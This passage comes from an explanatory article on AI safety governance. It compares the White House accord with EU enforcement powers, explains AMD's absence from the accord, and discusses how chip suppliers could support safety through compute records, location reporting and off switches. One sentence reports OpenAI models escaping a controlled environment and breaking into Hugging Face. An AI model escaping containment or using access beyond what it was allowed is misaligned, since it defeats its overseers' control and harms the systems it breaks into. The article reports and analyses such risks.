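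Sánchez also suggested that the industry's safety warnings may be partly an attempt to attract investors. Calling a product dangerously powerful can make it sound impressive, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. But if governments adopted Amodei's plan, it would slow the development of Anthropic's own models, which is a reason to doubt that the warnings were just marketing.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers that the Force lacks:

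| | White House accord | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | The six that signed | Developers that supply general-purpose models in the EU |
| Who does the checking | An auditor each company hires | The Commission, which can demand evaluations before a model reaches the market |
| Power to restrict a model | None | Yes |
| Largest fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

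The largest fine for OpenAI, which has annualised revenue of about $50 billion, would be around $1.5 billion. That is only about ten days of its recent operating losses, so losing access to European customers would probably matter more to the company.

The European powers also have limits. A check just before a model goes on sale may come too late to prevent accidents like the one in which OpenAI models escaped from a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face.

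### Whether AMD signed the accord

AMD did not sign the accord. Reuters wrote that the companies attending the meeting had agreed to work with independent auditors, but not all of them had. Su attended, as did Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, yet none of their companies was among the six that signed in September or the six that accepted deadlines in December.

AMD's absence doesn't show that it opposes the accord. Its promises apply mainly to companies that develop advanced models, and AMD mainly sells chips. Nvidia did sign, but it also develops models. In the Reuters and Central News Agency accounts, Su praises the meeting but doesn't say why AMD didn't sign or whether anyone had asked it to.

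The distinction between chip companies and model developers may not last. AMD had just announced that it would buy World Labs, an AI developer co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for $8.2 billion. Su told reporters that AMD was innovating at every level from hardware to models. As AMD's own models become more capable, it will have less reason to stay outside an agreement on monitoring them.

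### What a chip supplier can do for safety

A chip supplier can make its products more secure. AMD's EPYC processors can already encrypt each customer's memory on a shared server, which makes it harder for a thief to copy a model. But encryption doesn't stop a model from misusing access that its developer has given it.

AMD could also give computing power to independent safety researchers, who often can't afford as much as the companies they study. One percent of the 1.07 million accelerators estimated earlier for 2027 would be about 10,700, worth $300 million to $510 million at $28,000 to $48,000 each. That is about half a percent of the revenue that AMD's forecast implies.

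Chip suppliers could be especially useful in verifying a slowdown, because they have records of where the computing power is. An MI455X can do about 20,000 trillion 8-bit calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would do 10²⁵ calculations in about a day and a half. A model trained with more than that is presumed under European law to pose a possible systemic risk. The same chips would take almost five months to reach a limit 100 times as high.

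Those 10,000 accelerators would fill about 140 Helios racks and need around 28 megawatts, less than 1% of the 3 gigawatts the analyst estimated for 2027. Inspectors would therefore need detailed records to catch a developer who broke the limit. AMD has some of these records, since it plans deliveries with its customers. But customers can move or resell machines, and AMD's records wouldn't cover accelerators made in China.

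Chips could help by reporting their location, as a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 proposed for chips subject to export controls. Some people would also build in a remote off switch. Nvidia has objected that hackers could exploit one, which is a reasonable concern for hospitals and banks that rely on the same chips.

AMD could also refuse to sell chips to companies with poor safety practices, and the shortage gives it some bargaining power. But it provides only about a tenth of the world's new AI computing power, so a customer it turned away could look for another supplier. Requiring customers to sign the accord would change little, because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, its three largest announced customers, have already signed.

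### AMD's interest in fast growth

Su has a strong commercial reason to prefer rapid AI development. AMD's forecast for 2027 depends on it, and AMD would have to pay for the parts it has ordered even if its customers slowed down.

How much a slowdown would cost AMD is less clear. If customers use a third of their new accelerators for training and a slowdown halves that demand, AMD's orders would fall by a sixth, or about $6.7 billion on the rough estimate of $40 billion in accelerator revenue for 2027. In a shortage, however, customers might use those accelerators to serve more users, and AMD would lose little at first. The greater risk would come later, if people lost interest without better models, as OpenAI's flat revenue after GPT-6.2 suggests they might.

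Su's interest is a reason to examine her argument carefully, but it doesn't make her wrong. Huang and Tung also sell hardware and hold similar views, so their agreement adds little independent support. Amodei has interests too, since Anthropic's revenue was higher than OpenAI's in the third quarter and a company that is ahead may benefit if everyone slows down.

AMD also has a financial reason to care about safety, because a serious accident could lead governments to restrict the data centres that use its chips. But if AMD spends money to prevent an accident, Nvidia and every other supplier also benefit, so each company is tempted to leave the spending to the others. That is a good reason for Su to want companies to act together, and for having a regulator that can make reluctant companies pay their share.
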